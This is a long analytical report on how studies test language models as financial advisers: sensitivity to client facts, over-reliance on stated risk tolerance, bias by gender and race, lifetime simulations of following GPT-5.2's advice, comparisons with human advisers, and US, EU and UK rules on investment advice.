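| Client aged 45 | 4% | 37% | 17% |
| Same client aged 28 | about 9% | about 56% | about 26% |

All three models recommended more risk for the younger client, which is reasonable because a 28-year-old has more working years to recover from a loss. But switching from GPT to Gemini raised the probability by 33 percentage points, more than making the client 17 years younger did in any model.

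The study chose this client because the recommendation was close to the boundary between two portfolios, where a small change has the most effect. Other clients can make a model look unresponsive. Some models always gave the safest portfolio to clients who called themselves conservative, so changing such a client's age would not change the recommendation. A tester should start from several different clients and ask the model to answer in sums of money, which can reveal smaller changes than a choice of three portfolios.

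The three models agreed on 72.9% of clients. Some of the disagreement came from how they treated the client's goal. GPT and Gemini recommended less risk for education savings than for retirement savings, while Claude recommended more. The study varied the goal separately from the number of years until the client needed the money, so the time horizon doesn't explain these differences. Taking less risk with education savings is easier to defend, since college is harder to postpone than retirement.

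Tests should also cover facts that should not affect the advice. For the 45-year-old, Gemini's probability of recommending the riskiest portfolio was 37% if the client was white and 27% to 29% if the client was Black, Hispanic or Asian. The study found no such effect in GPT or Claude, but its test was not sensitive enough to establish that Gemini differs from them. Material outside the profile can also influence advice. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) showed models images unrelated to the investment decision. Positive images made the models choose the risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often, but hardly changed their estimates of the probability that the asset was good.

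### Which facts carry the weight

*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) measured how far models tailor advice to the individual, which Lo and Ross had called for two years earlier. They created 1,000 synthetic clients using Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the whole range of each characteristic and keeps the characteristics almost unrelated. A difference in advice between older and younger clients therefore could not simply be due to income. The clients were 25 to 75 years old, earned $15,000 to $920,000, and had up to $8.2 million in savings and $2 million in debt.

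GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, each built a portfolio for every client from 20 products, including savings accounts, government bonds, index funds and cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo then fitted a much simpler statistical model that predicts how much a language model puts into each type of investment from the facts about the client. The simpler model shows how much each fact contributes to the prediction. Ross and Lo scale these contributions so that they add up to 1 and calculate

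feature concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

where s₁ is the first fact's share and k is the number of facts. If three facts have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the concentration is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. Three equal shares would give 0.33, and a single fact that determined everything would give 1. The measure is informative only if the simpler model predicts the advice well. For GPT-4o's stock recommendations, it explained 88% of the variation, and the concentration was 0.78.

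| Model | Weight of risk tolerance in stock advice | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |

According to the study's text, risk tolerance accounts for 57% to 88% of the weight in most models, while GPT-5.4 spreads the weight more widely. In the appendix figures above, Mini also falls below that range. In all four models, the client's stated risk tolerance still counted for more than all the other facts combined. Age and the number of years until the client needed the money came next, and income contributed very little. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, in which a decision that should depend on many facts comes to depend on one or two.

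Relying heavily on one fact can be sensible. For tax-advantaged accounts, the most important fact was whether the client had an education goal, which carried 84% of the weight in GPT-4o. One of the products in that group was a 529 plan, a US account for education costs, which is of little use to someone with no such costs. Relying so heavily on one fact is harder to defend when deciding what share of the portfolio to put in stocks.

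The weights also depend on which clients the researchers choose. Ross and Lo included about the same number of clients at each of the four levels of risk tolerance. If nearly all the clients had been moderate, risk tolerance would have explained less of the variation in advice, even if the model followed the same rule. The 88% therefore describes GPT-4o's advice to this set of clients and could be quite different for a bank's actual customers.

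### Better explanations, more similar portfolios

Ross and Lo repeated the test with web search, since commercial advisers are likely to have it. The model rarely used search when it was optional, so they required the model to look up interest rates, market performance and economic conditions.

Portfolios became more diversified in all four models, though only slightly in GPT-5.4. In the three GPT-5.4 models, different clients' portfolios also became more alike. Ross and Lo measure similarity by dividing the overlap between two portfolios by their combined extent:

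similarity = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) / Σ max(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the percentages that two clients hold in product i. If one client has 60% in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund, and another has the reverse, the similarity is (40 + 40) / (60 + 60), or 0.67. Average similarity rose from 0.33 to 0.42 in Nano, from 0.38 to 0.42 in Mini and from 0.36 to 0.43 in GPT-5.4, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.26. Ross and Lo suspect that search steers the models towards the same current products. The instructions may have contributed, because interest rates and economic conditions are the same for every client.

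Two other language models compared Nano's written explanations with and without search, and judged the version with search more relevant to the client 87% of the time. A firm that checked tailoring by reading the explanations would have concluded that search improved it, even though Nano's portfolios had the largest rise in similarity.

Low similarity does not prove that advice is well tailored either. GPT-4o had the least similar portfolios but relied most heavily on one answer. A model could score well on this measure by giving clients one of four very different portfolios, one for each level of risk tolerance, and ignoring everything else about them.

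Ross and Lo report that search raised GPT-4o's feature concentration for stocks by 16%, but this conflicts with their appendix. The appendix lists risk tolerance at 80.8% of the weight with search, so the concentration could be at most about 0.69, which is lower than the 0.78 without search.

### How much weight risk tolerance deserves

Not everyone regards heavy reliance on risk tolerance as a failure. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles. Ross and Lo report that Fieberg and colleagues found the models' responses to stated risk tolerance appropriate and broadly consistent with portfolio theory.

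The simplest version of that theory supports them. It gives the best share in stocks as

stock share = (expected stock return − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance of stock returns)

Suppose stocks are expected to earn 4 percentage points more than a safe account, and their returns have a standard deviation of 18%, so the variance is 0.0324. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 would hold about 62% in stocks, and one with a risk aversion of 4 would hold about 31%. Risk aversion is the only input to the formula that differs between investors.

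However, the formula leaves out wages, debts and when the investor needs the money. Those facts determine risk capacity, which suitability rules also require an adviser to consider. The answer to a risk question is also a noisy measure of risk aversion, so even an adviser who accepted the formula should not rely on one answer as heavily as these models do.

Newer models still respond strongly to that answer. Bakshi and colleagues described 100 US households to seven current models and varied only a risk rating from 0 to 10. Raising the rating from 0 to 10 increased the recommended stock share by 48 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth. At 10, the models recommended an average of 85% stocks for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 and over.

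Recommending no stocks to someone who refuses all risk is defensible. The greater danger is with clients who are willing to take a lot of risk, when their finances should limit how much they take. The models do reduce risk for older clients, and *AI Financial Advice* likewise found that GPT-5.2 recommends a smaller share of stocks as people get older. There is less evidence that the models reduce risk for clients who have debt or lack savings.

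*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* found that the number of years until the client needed the money was a dominant influence on the models' advice, alongside risk tolerance. This is more favourable to the models than Ross and Lo's finding that it was secondary. The models were newer, but the test was also different, with only three portfolios and nine facts about each client. None of those facts was about savings or debt, so the study cannot show whether newer models use that information better.

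*One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, gave leading models the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, using each country's language. It found that the models did not account for a household's assets and debts even when the prompt stated them. The advice was nearly the same in every country, although the explanations referred to local conditions, and it depended more on the model than on the country.

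### What models assume and what they favour

When a client leaves out information, the model has to fill the gap, and different models may fill it differently. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had three models answer a broker's risk questionnaire as "an individual investor", 100 times each. GPT-4o had the highest average risk score, at 24.7, compared with 20.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19.7 for Llama 3.1. Gemini was the most consistent.

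The scores changed greatly when the prompt described the investor. Gemini scored 8 when answering as someone with below-average wealth and 31 as someone with above-average wealth. Part of that difference is reasonable, because the questionnaire covers which investments the person has owned, and richer people have usually owned more kinds. But it also covers willingness to take risks, which can't be inferred from wealth alone. The scores are weak evidence about today's advice, because these models are old and answering as an investor is not the same as advising one.

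The choice of investments within the stock portion can also be a problem. *Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) asked early versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and willingness to take risks. The models put more than 93% of the stock money into US companies, compared with 59% in a global index fund. Over half of the portfolio went into individual shares and actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments to try to beat the market. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar biases.

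A US investor might have good reasons to hold more than 59% in US companies. The concentration also did not clearly hurt returns. Over the study's 18 months, the ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios did about as well as the index fund after adjusting for risk. Winder and colleagues attribute this mainly to a boom in technology shares, which made up a large part of those portfolios and could just as easily have fallen.

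The most relevant result for our client comes from Winder and colleagues, who measured how much money went into the three stocks that investors had traded most in the previous three months. The proportion ranged from 0.67% for cautious investors to 38.18% for those willing to take a lot of risk. Willingness to take risk is a good reason to put more money into stocks, but a poor reason to concentrate it in fewer companies. Spreading money across many companies removes much of the risk from any one of them failing, usually without lowering the expected return. If our client says they are comfortable with risk, the model should not treat that as support for putting $20,000 into one company.

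Telling ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes, such as poor diversification, reduced the US share to about 80% and largely removed the excess of heavily traded stocks. An instruction that only ruled out management fees worked less well, and fees remained above those of the index fund. The broader instruction is easy to add, but a firm would still have to check the resulting portfolios.

In *Fund2Persona*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to make advice less generic by giving a model the investment style of a real fund, drawn from the fund's filings and past trades. They matched each of 50 simulated investors with a suitable style. After five turns of conversation, a language model judge rated the matched adviser above a generic one in 69% of comparisons, up from 51% after three turns. The matched adviser's advice may well have been more specific, but the comparisons did not measure whether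 it suited the investor's finances.

### How human advisers compare

Human advisers also tailor portfolios imperfectly. Bakshi and colleagues cite evidence that they often recommend similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. Advisers' own preferences also affect their advice. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), a draft of a later published study, surveyed 190 advisers in Western European private banking. An adviser whose own portfolio had 31 percentage points more in shares than another's typically had clients with about 5 points more in shares.

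That link could arise because clients choose advisers who think like them. To rule this out, Baeckström and Matkovskyy gave advisers the same ten fictional wealthy clients and asked them to choose one of seven portfolios for each. Advisers whose own portfolios were riskier were still more likely to recommend the riskiest options, but their own holdings made no such difference to the safer recommendations.

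In the draft, Gemini did something similar when the prompt included the adviser's personal details and holdings, even though the prompt also told it to ignore them. The effect almost disappeared when the prompt left out those details. A firm should therefore keep the adviser's own investments out of the prompt.

The published study compared the advisers with nine models. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did and responded less to differences between clients. The table shows what £100,000 would become in 20 years and the annual growth each figure implies.

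| Recommendation | Value after 20 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average human adviser, before fees | £230,700 | 4.27% |
| Average human adviser, after a 1% annual fee | £190,300 | 3.27% |
| Most cautious model, no fee | £189,100 | 3.24% |

The fee removes almost all of the human advisers' advantage, and any annual fee above 1.03% would leave the client worse off than with the most cautious model. That model is also an extreme case. Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the advisers' recommendations. However, a matching spread does not mean that each client got similar advice, because the spread would be the same if a model swapped the retiree's portfolio with the young professional's.

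The 20-year values are projections, and under their assumptions a riskier portfolio will nearly always look better. In the 2025 draft, a portfolio one step safer had an expected return about 1 percentage point lower per year, while its volatility over ten years differed by only about 0.35 points. Someone who needs the money in three years, or who would sell everything in a crash, could do worse with a riskier portfolio. The fictional clients were also far richer than most people who turn to a chatbot because they cannot afford an adviser.

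Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, found that both professionals and ordinary people adjusted their recommendations to the client broadly as portfolio theory suggests. Professionals adjusted more, but both groups were also influenced by their own circumstances and portfolios. In a 2026 paper by the same team, according to Bakshi and colleagues, a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to the client's declared risk tolerance as the advice of either group.

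People may be less sensitive to the risk answer because they give more weight to other facts, or because they tailor less overall. The survey by Baeckström and Matkovskyy gives some support to the first explanation. Advisers recommended less risk to older clients, and their recommendations correlated about as strongly with age (−0.41) as with how much risk they thought the client would accept (0.40). The survey used only ten fictional clients, though, so other details in the clients' stories may explain the correlation with age.

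The flaws of human advisers weaken the case for preferring them, but they do not make a model's advice suitable. The preferences of 190 advisers differ and partly cancel out across their clients, whereas a fault in a popular model affects everyone who uses it. But a firm can test a model on hundreds of clients in an afternoon and correct a fault for all of them at once. Baeckström and Matkovskyy favour having a model write the first draft and a professional challenge it. The firm should then record what the professional changes and why, because the changes could reintroduce the adviser's own preferences.

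### Changing only our client's debt

Debt is an especially useful fact to vary for our client, because the right response to credit card debt at 22% interest does not depend on a view of the stock market. The tester keeps the client at 34, with $60,000 in an ordinary savings account, $4,000 of monthly spending and the same answer to the risk question. The prompt asks for a plan that divides the whole $60,000 into dollar amounts for uses including debt repayment, cash, diversified funds and the company's shares.

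| Debt | What the plan should do |
|---|---|
| None | Divide $60,000 between cash and investments |
| $9,000 at 22% | Repay $9,000, then divide the remaining $51,000 in a similar way |
| $9,000 at 2% | Stay close to the plan with no debt, since repayment is not urgent |
| $45,000 at 22% | Repay the debt and keep the remaining $15,000 as cash, with nothing for shares |

The second and third versions differ only in the interest rate, so comparing them shows whether the model's advice reflects the cost of the debt or only its existence. In the last version, the $15,000 would cover less than four months of spending, which is too little to risk on shares.

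The tester should check where the money goes as well as whether the plan changes. Suppose a model recommends $30,000 in stock funds and $30,000 in cash for a client with no debt. If it recommends the same plan when the client has the $9,000 card balance, it has ignored the debt. If it moves $5,000 from stocks to cash, it has responded to the debt, but the client still pays 22% on the card while the cash earns 4%. A test that only checked whether the plan changed would count that move as a success.

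Ross and Lo found that debt was not the most important fact for any type of investment in any of the four models. But their test gave the models little chance to respond well to debt, because none of the 20 products was debt repayment and a model could only move money between investments. The published list of client characteristics also includes the amount of debt but no interest rate. Chatbots have done fairly well when asked directly how to pay off debt, so a current model would probably at least mention the card. It is less certain that the recommended dollar amounts would change to match.

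The tester can then run all four versions ten times each with a cautious, a moderate and a bold answer to the risk question, for a total of 120 requests. The plan should put repaying the 22% card first for all three clients. If the bold client's plan repays less of the card than the cautious client's, the model is giving the risk answer too much weight.

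## Simulating what advice does over a lifetime

Testing one recommendation cannot show where years of advice would lead, because each year's choice changes what the client has to ask about the next. Small differences also add up. If stocks earn 6.4 percentage points a year more than a safe account, holding 3 percentage points less of a portfolio in stocks lowers its return by about 0.19 points a year. Few clients would notice, but someone who saved the same amount every year from age 22 to 60, at an average return of about 6%, would end up with roughly 4% less.

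*AI Financial Advice*, by Taha Choukhmane, Tim de Silva, Weidong Lin and Matthew Akuzawa, measures such effects by simulating people who follow GPT-5.2's advice every year of their adult lives. The four economists circulated a draft in March 2026 and, in July, a revision that added a newer model.

### What life cycle theory prescribes

Their benchmark is a life cycle model of a person who earns an uncertain wage, may lose their job, retires at 65, and decides every year how much to spend and how to invest the rest. The best plan gives the most satisfaction over the person's whole life, assuming an extra $1,000 is worth more in a lean year than in a good one.

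*Popular Personal Financial Advice versus the Professors* (Choi, 2022) explains that economists start with the right level of spending and treat saving as whatever is left over. Income tends to peak in middle age, so in the simplest version of this approach people save little or borrow when young, save heavily in midlife and spend their savings in retirement. If wages are risky, they also keep a reserve. Popular finance books usually give different advice, and 21 of those Choi surveyed recommend saving the same share of income at every age, most often 10% to 15%. Such rules are easy to calculate, and they help people with limited willpower.

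The theory also counts future wages as an asset. Wages that don't depend on the stock market behave rather like a bond, so a young person can afford to hold more stocks. Choi, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Practical Finance*, build on this formula:

stock share = a × (1 + H / W), limited to between 0% and 100%

Here a is the share of savings the person would hold in stocks with no future income, H is today's value of their future wages and pension, and W is their savings. The simpler formula in the previous section gave a = 31% for a fairly cautious investor. Suppose our client has $51,000 left after repaying the card, and future earnings worth $800,000 today. The formula gives 517%, which the limit reduces to 100%. For a 65-year-old with $1 million in savings and a pension worth $300,000, it gives about 40%. Both figures refer to a broad stock fund, so they do not support buying one company's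 shares.

Missing the ideal share of stocks costs less than one might expect. Choi and colleagues calculated that holding "100 minus your age" percent in stocks costs the equivalent of 2.00% of lifetime spending on average, and holding a constant 60% costs 3.75%.

### From a question to a year's choices

Choukhmane and his co-authors recruited 1,000 US adults online and kept 952 usable responses. Each person described their finances, asked how much to spend over the coming year, and asked how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount.

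The simulation then follows 1,000 invented people who start at 22 with no savings and die by 90. One of them, at 26, earns $68,810 ($62,223 after tax) and has $24,380 saved. A year goes like this:

1. Software draws a prompt at random from respondents of similar age, income and employment status. This one came from a 25-year-old who earned about $75,000 and wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings.
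2. The software replaces the writer's age, income and savings with those of the simulated person.
3. GPT-5.2 answers in at most 200 words. It suggests an emergency fund, investing 15% to 25% of pay, and moving $300 to $600 a month into an account reserved for fun.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the answer into amounts: $44,378 to spend, $5,400 for cash and bonds, and $12,445 for diversified stock funds.
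5. The software draws the year's events. Here the person keeps the job, income rises to $73,016, and investment returns bring the savings to $43,310.

The next year begins from those figures, with another respondent's prompt and no record of the earlier advice.

The translation in step 4 looks wrong. The $5,400 equals twelve payments of $450, the midpoint of the suggested transfer to the fun account. GPT-5.2's advice was to spend that money, but GPT-5 Mini appears to have counted it as saving. That would raise the saving rate from 20% of take-home pay to 29%. Such mistakes probably do not explain the main results, because Choukhmane and colleagues got very similar lifetime patterns when they had GPT-5.2 give the amounts directly.

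### What following the advice would change

A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and the average stock share was about 30%. Applying the advice once to their actual finances would raise the proportion who own stocks by 5 to 10 percentage points and the average share by about 5 points. Following it every year in the simulation raised stock shares to as much as 40 points above those of respondents of the same age. The March draft reports stock ownership above 99%, but the July tables show 87% for employed people in their twenties and nearly 100% at later ages.

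Savings also grew. Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30, whereas more than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than that. Emergency funds and other ready cash came up in 84% of GPT-5.2's answers but only 6% of the prompts. By retirement, about 35% of the simulated people owned some individual shares, which made up only 2% to 3% of their savings on average, while our client is considering putting in a third.

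Part of this improvement must come from the simulated people's perfect discipline. They follow the plan every year and start without debts, while the respondents had to save through whatever happened in their lives. The study therefore shows that the advice is broadly sensible, but it cannot show how much better off real users would be.

The table compares the advice with the theory's plan for people in work.

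| Age | Stock share, advice | Stock share, theory | Yearly spending, advice | Yearly spending, theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | 45% | 86% | $34,637 | $25,450 |
| 30–39 | 69% | 97% | $47,804 | $43,469 |
| 40–49 | 73% | 82% | $53,918 | $64,936 |
| 50–59 | 66% | 67% | $54,914 | $85,830 |
| 60–64 | 59% | 57% | $53,437 | $99,249 |

The stock shares nearly match after age 50. The gap is large in people's twenties mainly because GPT-5.2 tells them to build a cash reserve before investing, as many human planners would.

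The spending columns are harder to interpret. By their early sixties, people who followed the advice and were still working had an average of $2.1 million, compared with $1.3 million under the theory, yet they spent only about half as much. The theory reproduces the advice only if people value satisfaction next year 3.4% more than satisfaction this year. Economists normally assume that people value next year's satisfaction less, and Choi and colleagues assume about 4% less. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similarly thrifty advice.

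Thrifty advice may still suit real people, because a high target can compensate for clients who save less than they are told to, such as 12% instead of 20%. The benchmark is also an odd model of steady spending, since spending under it nearly quadruples between a person's twenties and early sixties.

### Job loss, retirement and rebalancing

The advice on job loss is harder to defend. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by roughly half, and the advice cut their spending by a similar proportion. Under the theory, spending barely falls because savings fill the gap. Unemployed people in their forties had an average of $487,529 in savings, yet under the advice they spent $21,539 a year, slightly less than their average benefits.

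Part of this may come from how the simulation chooses prompts. It matches people on age, employment and income but not on wealth, so someone with half a million dollars may ask for help in the words of someone who has almost nothing. Adding the person's exact savings to the prompt hardly changed the result, but the rest of the prompt kept its original wording.

In retirement, more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings. Under the theory, retirees should spend faster, but everyone in the simulation knows they will die by 90. Slower spending would help a real retiree who lives to 97. Rounding is a clearer sign of generic advice, with 31% of the recommended saving rates being multiples of 10%.

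GPT-5.2 also rarely told people to rebalance, which means moving money between investments to restore the intended mix. If our client has $30,000 in stock funds and $20,000 in cash, 60% is in stocks. A 25% rise in the funds lifts that to 65%, and the client would have to sell $3,000 of them to return to 60%. The researchers compared actual changes in the stock share with the changes that market movements alone would cause. A slope of 0 means people fully restore their mix, and a slope of 1 means they let it drift. The advice had a slope of 1.01, compared with about 0.5 for real households in an earlier study.

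The simulation may overstate this fault somewhat. The March draft found target-date funds, which rebalance automatically, in 17% of the answers. But the simulation records only four kinds of asset, so it treats these funds as ordinary stocks and bonds and lets the mix drift.

### What a better prompt fixes

The researchers also wrote an "academic" prompt that gives the person's age, job, income and balances, states the expected returns, and tells the model to act as a trained adviser in the client's best interest. It then asks how much to spend and whether to move money between accounts. The table combines the paper's two versions, whose results barely differ on the ordinary prompts.

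| | Ordinary prompts | Ordinary prompts with all figures added | Academic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving rates that are multiples of 10% | 31% | 19% | 15% |
| Withdrawals at or below 4% | 98% | 92% | 9% |
| Spending after job loss | Falls about as much as income | Nearly the same | Falls less and recovers sooner |
| Rebalancing | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

Supplying the figures helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from something else in the academic prompt. For withdrawals, one likely cause is a sentence saying that the client does not care about wealth after death. That is a good reason to spend faster, and hardly any respondents had mentioned what they wanted to leave behind. GPT-5.2's withdrawal advice may therefore have changed because the prompt gave it a new goal, rather than because the prompt was better written.

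The failure to rebalance is more telling, because the academic prompt asked directly about moving money between accounts. A firm could have ordinary software check the asset mix each year, or recommend funds that rebalance automatically. It should not expect clients to solve the problem by asking better questions.

Most people who ask for financial advice leave out details that an economist would include. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* (Vereckey) gives a typical example, in which a user asked only where to invest $50 initially and $25 a month after that. This is another reason for a chatbot to ask for missing facts.

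### Whose questions lead to more wealth

To compare groups, the researchers reran the simulation with prompts from only one group at a time, keeping wages, job losses and market returns the same.

| Prompts written by | Savings at 60, compared with the other group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions | $46,000 less (4.1%) | 1.6 points less in stocks |
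| People who had not used AI for financial advice | $100,000 less (5.7%) | 4.3% less saved |
| Women | $60,000 less (4.1%) | 2.9 points less in stocks |

The exact sizes are uncertain. The gap for women could plausibly be from 1% to 7%, based on the March draft's standard errors. Some age and income groups contained only 14 prompts, which the simulation used repeatedly, so a few unusual writers could have affected the results.

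Gaps that come from holding fewer stocks do not necessarily mean worse advice, since the risk is lower too. The gap for people new to AI is more worrying because it comes from saving less. In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), de Silva attributes the gap for people with lower financial literacy to prompts that conveyed less about their finances. The survey gives this some support. Among people who got three or fewer of the five questions right, 70% included a number in their prompts, compared with 78% of those with a perfect score.

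### Separating the question from the answer

The gap between men and women could arise because they ask different things or because the model treats them differently. To separate these causes, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" each time they used one. They then fitted

change in stock share = d × (a woman wrote it) + s × (the label is "woman") + average for similar people + error

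Prompts written by women led to a smaller share in diversified stock funds, whatever the label, with d estimated at −0.96 percentage points. For identical prompts, the label "woman" lowered the share further, with s estimated at −0.54 points. About two-thirds of the combined 1.50-point difference came from the prompts and one-third from the model's response to the label. Labels for race had no clear effect.

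Vereckey applies this split to the gap in wealth, as the March draft did. The July revision more carefully limits it to a single year's recommendation. The experiment also leaves out prompts that mention gender, for which the March draft found a much larger gap in stock shares.

The two-thirds may also include some unequal treatment by the model. A prompt can hint at gender without stating it, and the model may respond to that hint. Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024), in *Implicit bias in LLMs*, sent 2,400 requests to GPT-4 that mentioned a stereotypically male or female profession but no gender. A summary of the research reports that the advice for "feminine" professions was less risky and more patronizing. GPT-4 is now old, but newer models could respond to the same kind of hint.

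Other studies find that models treat men and women differently. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a "Wo"*, changed only "man" to "woman" in prompts to 33 models, and the recommended share in stock funds fell by 1.8 percentage points on average. More information about the investor reduced the gap but did not remove it. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) reports that models gave men more complex tax and estate planning, including trusts, and gave women narrower tax-saving tips. *Gender differences in financial advice*, based on about 27,000 meetings, finds that human advisers also treated men and women differently, recommending more expensive funds to women.

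Choukhmane told Vereckey that some variation may be justified because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk. A longer life is a reason to save more, and arguably to hold more stocks when young, so this does not obviously justify the lower stock share that the label produced.

### How far to trust the simulation

Some of the simulation's results depend heavily on its assumption that stocks will continue to beat safe savings by 6.4 percentage points a year, the US average from 1925 to 2006. Choi and colleagues use premiums of 2 to 4 points, measured slightly differently, and cite a forecast of 1.9 points for large US companies. With premiums that low, the simulated savers would retire with much less money and would lose less by holding fewer stocks.

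Harford (2023), in *What economists get wrong about personal finance*, objects more broadly that divorce, illness, inheritance and career changes make a spending plan that covers several decades look unrealistic. Saving a fixed 15% may therefore be inefficient but robust. This is a good defence of simple saving rules, but it does not excuse the advice on job loss, because a reserve is meant for events that nobody planned.

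The simulation also leaves out borrowing and counts debt payments as ordinary spending. If our client repaid the $9,000 card debt on GPT-5.2's advice, the simulation would record the repayment as a year of heavy consumption and omit the interest saved. The study therefore cannot measure the benefit of repaying the debt, which is the most valuable advice this client could get.

It also doesn't measure what people do after reading an answer. Most users in the FCA's survey did not follow the AI's suggestion. People may also follow only part of it, for example by buying the stock fund and skipping the emergency savings, which could leave them worse off than if they had ignored both.

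The lack of memory probably makes simulated lives too similar. Across five repeats of an identical request, the stock share had a typical standard deviation of 6.5 points. If this variation is independent from year to year, averaging over 40 years reduces it to about 1 point. The simulation also gives each person a new respondent's prompt every year, so anxious and confident questions average out. A real client who asks anxious questions for 40 years would get cautious advice throughout, especially from a chatbot that remembers them. Differences between individuals could therefore be much larger than the 4% to 6% between groups.

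A firm can test its system with a sequence of only three years. In the first, our client repays the card and invests part of the remaining $51,000. In the second, the stock funds rise by 25%, and the tester checks whether the model advises restoring the mix. In the third, the client loses their job, still spends $4,000 a month, and receives $2,000 a month in benefits. If $51,000 is left by then, it would cover the shortfall for just over two years, so advice to cut spending to $2,000 a month immediately would fail the test. The tester should run the sequence once in a continuing conversation and once with a new chat each year, because memory could help the model keep to a plan or make it repeat an old mistake.

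## Deciding what the model may do and who is responsible

A model that passes these tests is not necessarily fit for every job, and a firm should demand more evidence when fewer people review the model's output before it affects a client's money. An analyst who gets a wrong debt figure from the model can open the 10-K and correct it. But if the model buys $20,000 of shares based on that figure, the client may not find out until the price falls.

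| Use | Example | Evidence to require first | Who can catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Locating the company's debts in its 10-K | Accuracy on questions with known answers, and a link to the source of every figure | The reader, by opening the source |
| Drafting for a professional | A first version of an adviser's letter | All of the above, plus rates of invented figures and omissions | The professional, before the client sees it |
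| Advising a client directly | "Repay the card, then buy a broad fund" | All of the above, plus tests that change one fact about the client at a time | Often only the client, who is poorly placed to judge |
| Acting on an account | Buying the shares | All of the above, plus trials in a simulated account that include false and malicious instructions | Software limits before the order, and afterwards whoever reads the log |

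Financial firms have been slower to put models in front of clients than to use them internally. Bagattini and colleagues found that 8 of 21 respondents at the 2024 ESMA workshop worked for organisations that already used language models in financing and investment, but only 3 of 20 worked for organisations that used them to deal with the public. Adoption has grown since. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of US brokerages have told FINRA, the industry's own regulator, that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

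A firm can also divide a task between a model and ordinary software. Tavasoli, Sharbaf and Madani (2025), in *Responsible Innovation*, advise firms to ask first whether they need a language model, and to let fixed rules make the final decision where compliance is at stake. For our client, a model could extract the debt and interest rate from the client's message. Software would block any recommendation to buy shares while the client owed money at more than, say, 10%. An auditor can read that rule and see why the software blocked an answer. The rule fails if the model reads 22% as 2.2%, so the client should confirm the figure before the software applies the rule.

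### Where information becomes advice

Anyone may explain to our client what a 10-K is. The rules on advice begin to apply when someone in the investment business recommends an investment to a particular person.

| Reply to our client | Likely status if a financial firm gave it |
|---|---|
| "The notes to the 10-K list the company's debts." | Information |
| "Most people with card debt at 22% should repay it before investing." | General guidance |
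| "Once you've repaid the card, put $5,000 into this company." | Regulated advice, because it is a personal recommendation |

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people and companies that earn money by advising others about securities. They owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means acting in the client's best interest and disclosing or avoiding conflicts of interest. The Act makes an exception for genuine publications, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied this exception to investment newsletters because their advice was impersonal. The exception seems much less likely to cover a chatbot that bases its advice on a client's salary and debts.

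Brokers, who carry out trades for customers, have had to follow Regulation Best Interest since June 2020. A broker that recommends a share to an ordinary customer must reasonably believe the recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given facts such as their age, finances, goals and risk tolerance. The rule covers only recommendations, so if a customer picks the shares alone, the broker can place the order without judging whether it is wise. Much of the argument about AI agents is therefore about who, if anyone, made the recommendation.

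The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about a transaction in a financial instrument. A firm may not make one until it has learned about the client's knowledge and experience, finances (including their ability to bear losses) and goals (including their risk tolerance). Under the detailed rules, using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability. A bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable fund therefore cannot avoid its duty to the client by blaming the company that built the model.

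The EU AI Act adds little on investment advice. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging whether people are creditworthy and pricing life and health insurance, but not recommending investments. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so a lender should confirm which date applies. The Act also requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, but telling them doesn't make the recommendation suitable.

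### Targeted support in Britain

Britain has created a category between guidance and advice, called targeted support. Freshfields' *FCA finalises targeted support rules* explains that a firm may suggest something designed for a group of people with common characteristics. For example, a firm might tell customers in their thirties who hold a lot of cash that a diversified fund could suit people in their position. According to the FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025), the regulator's board made the final rules on February 26, 2026, and they took effect on April 6.

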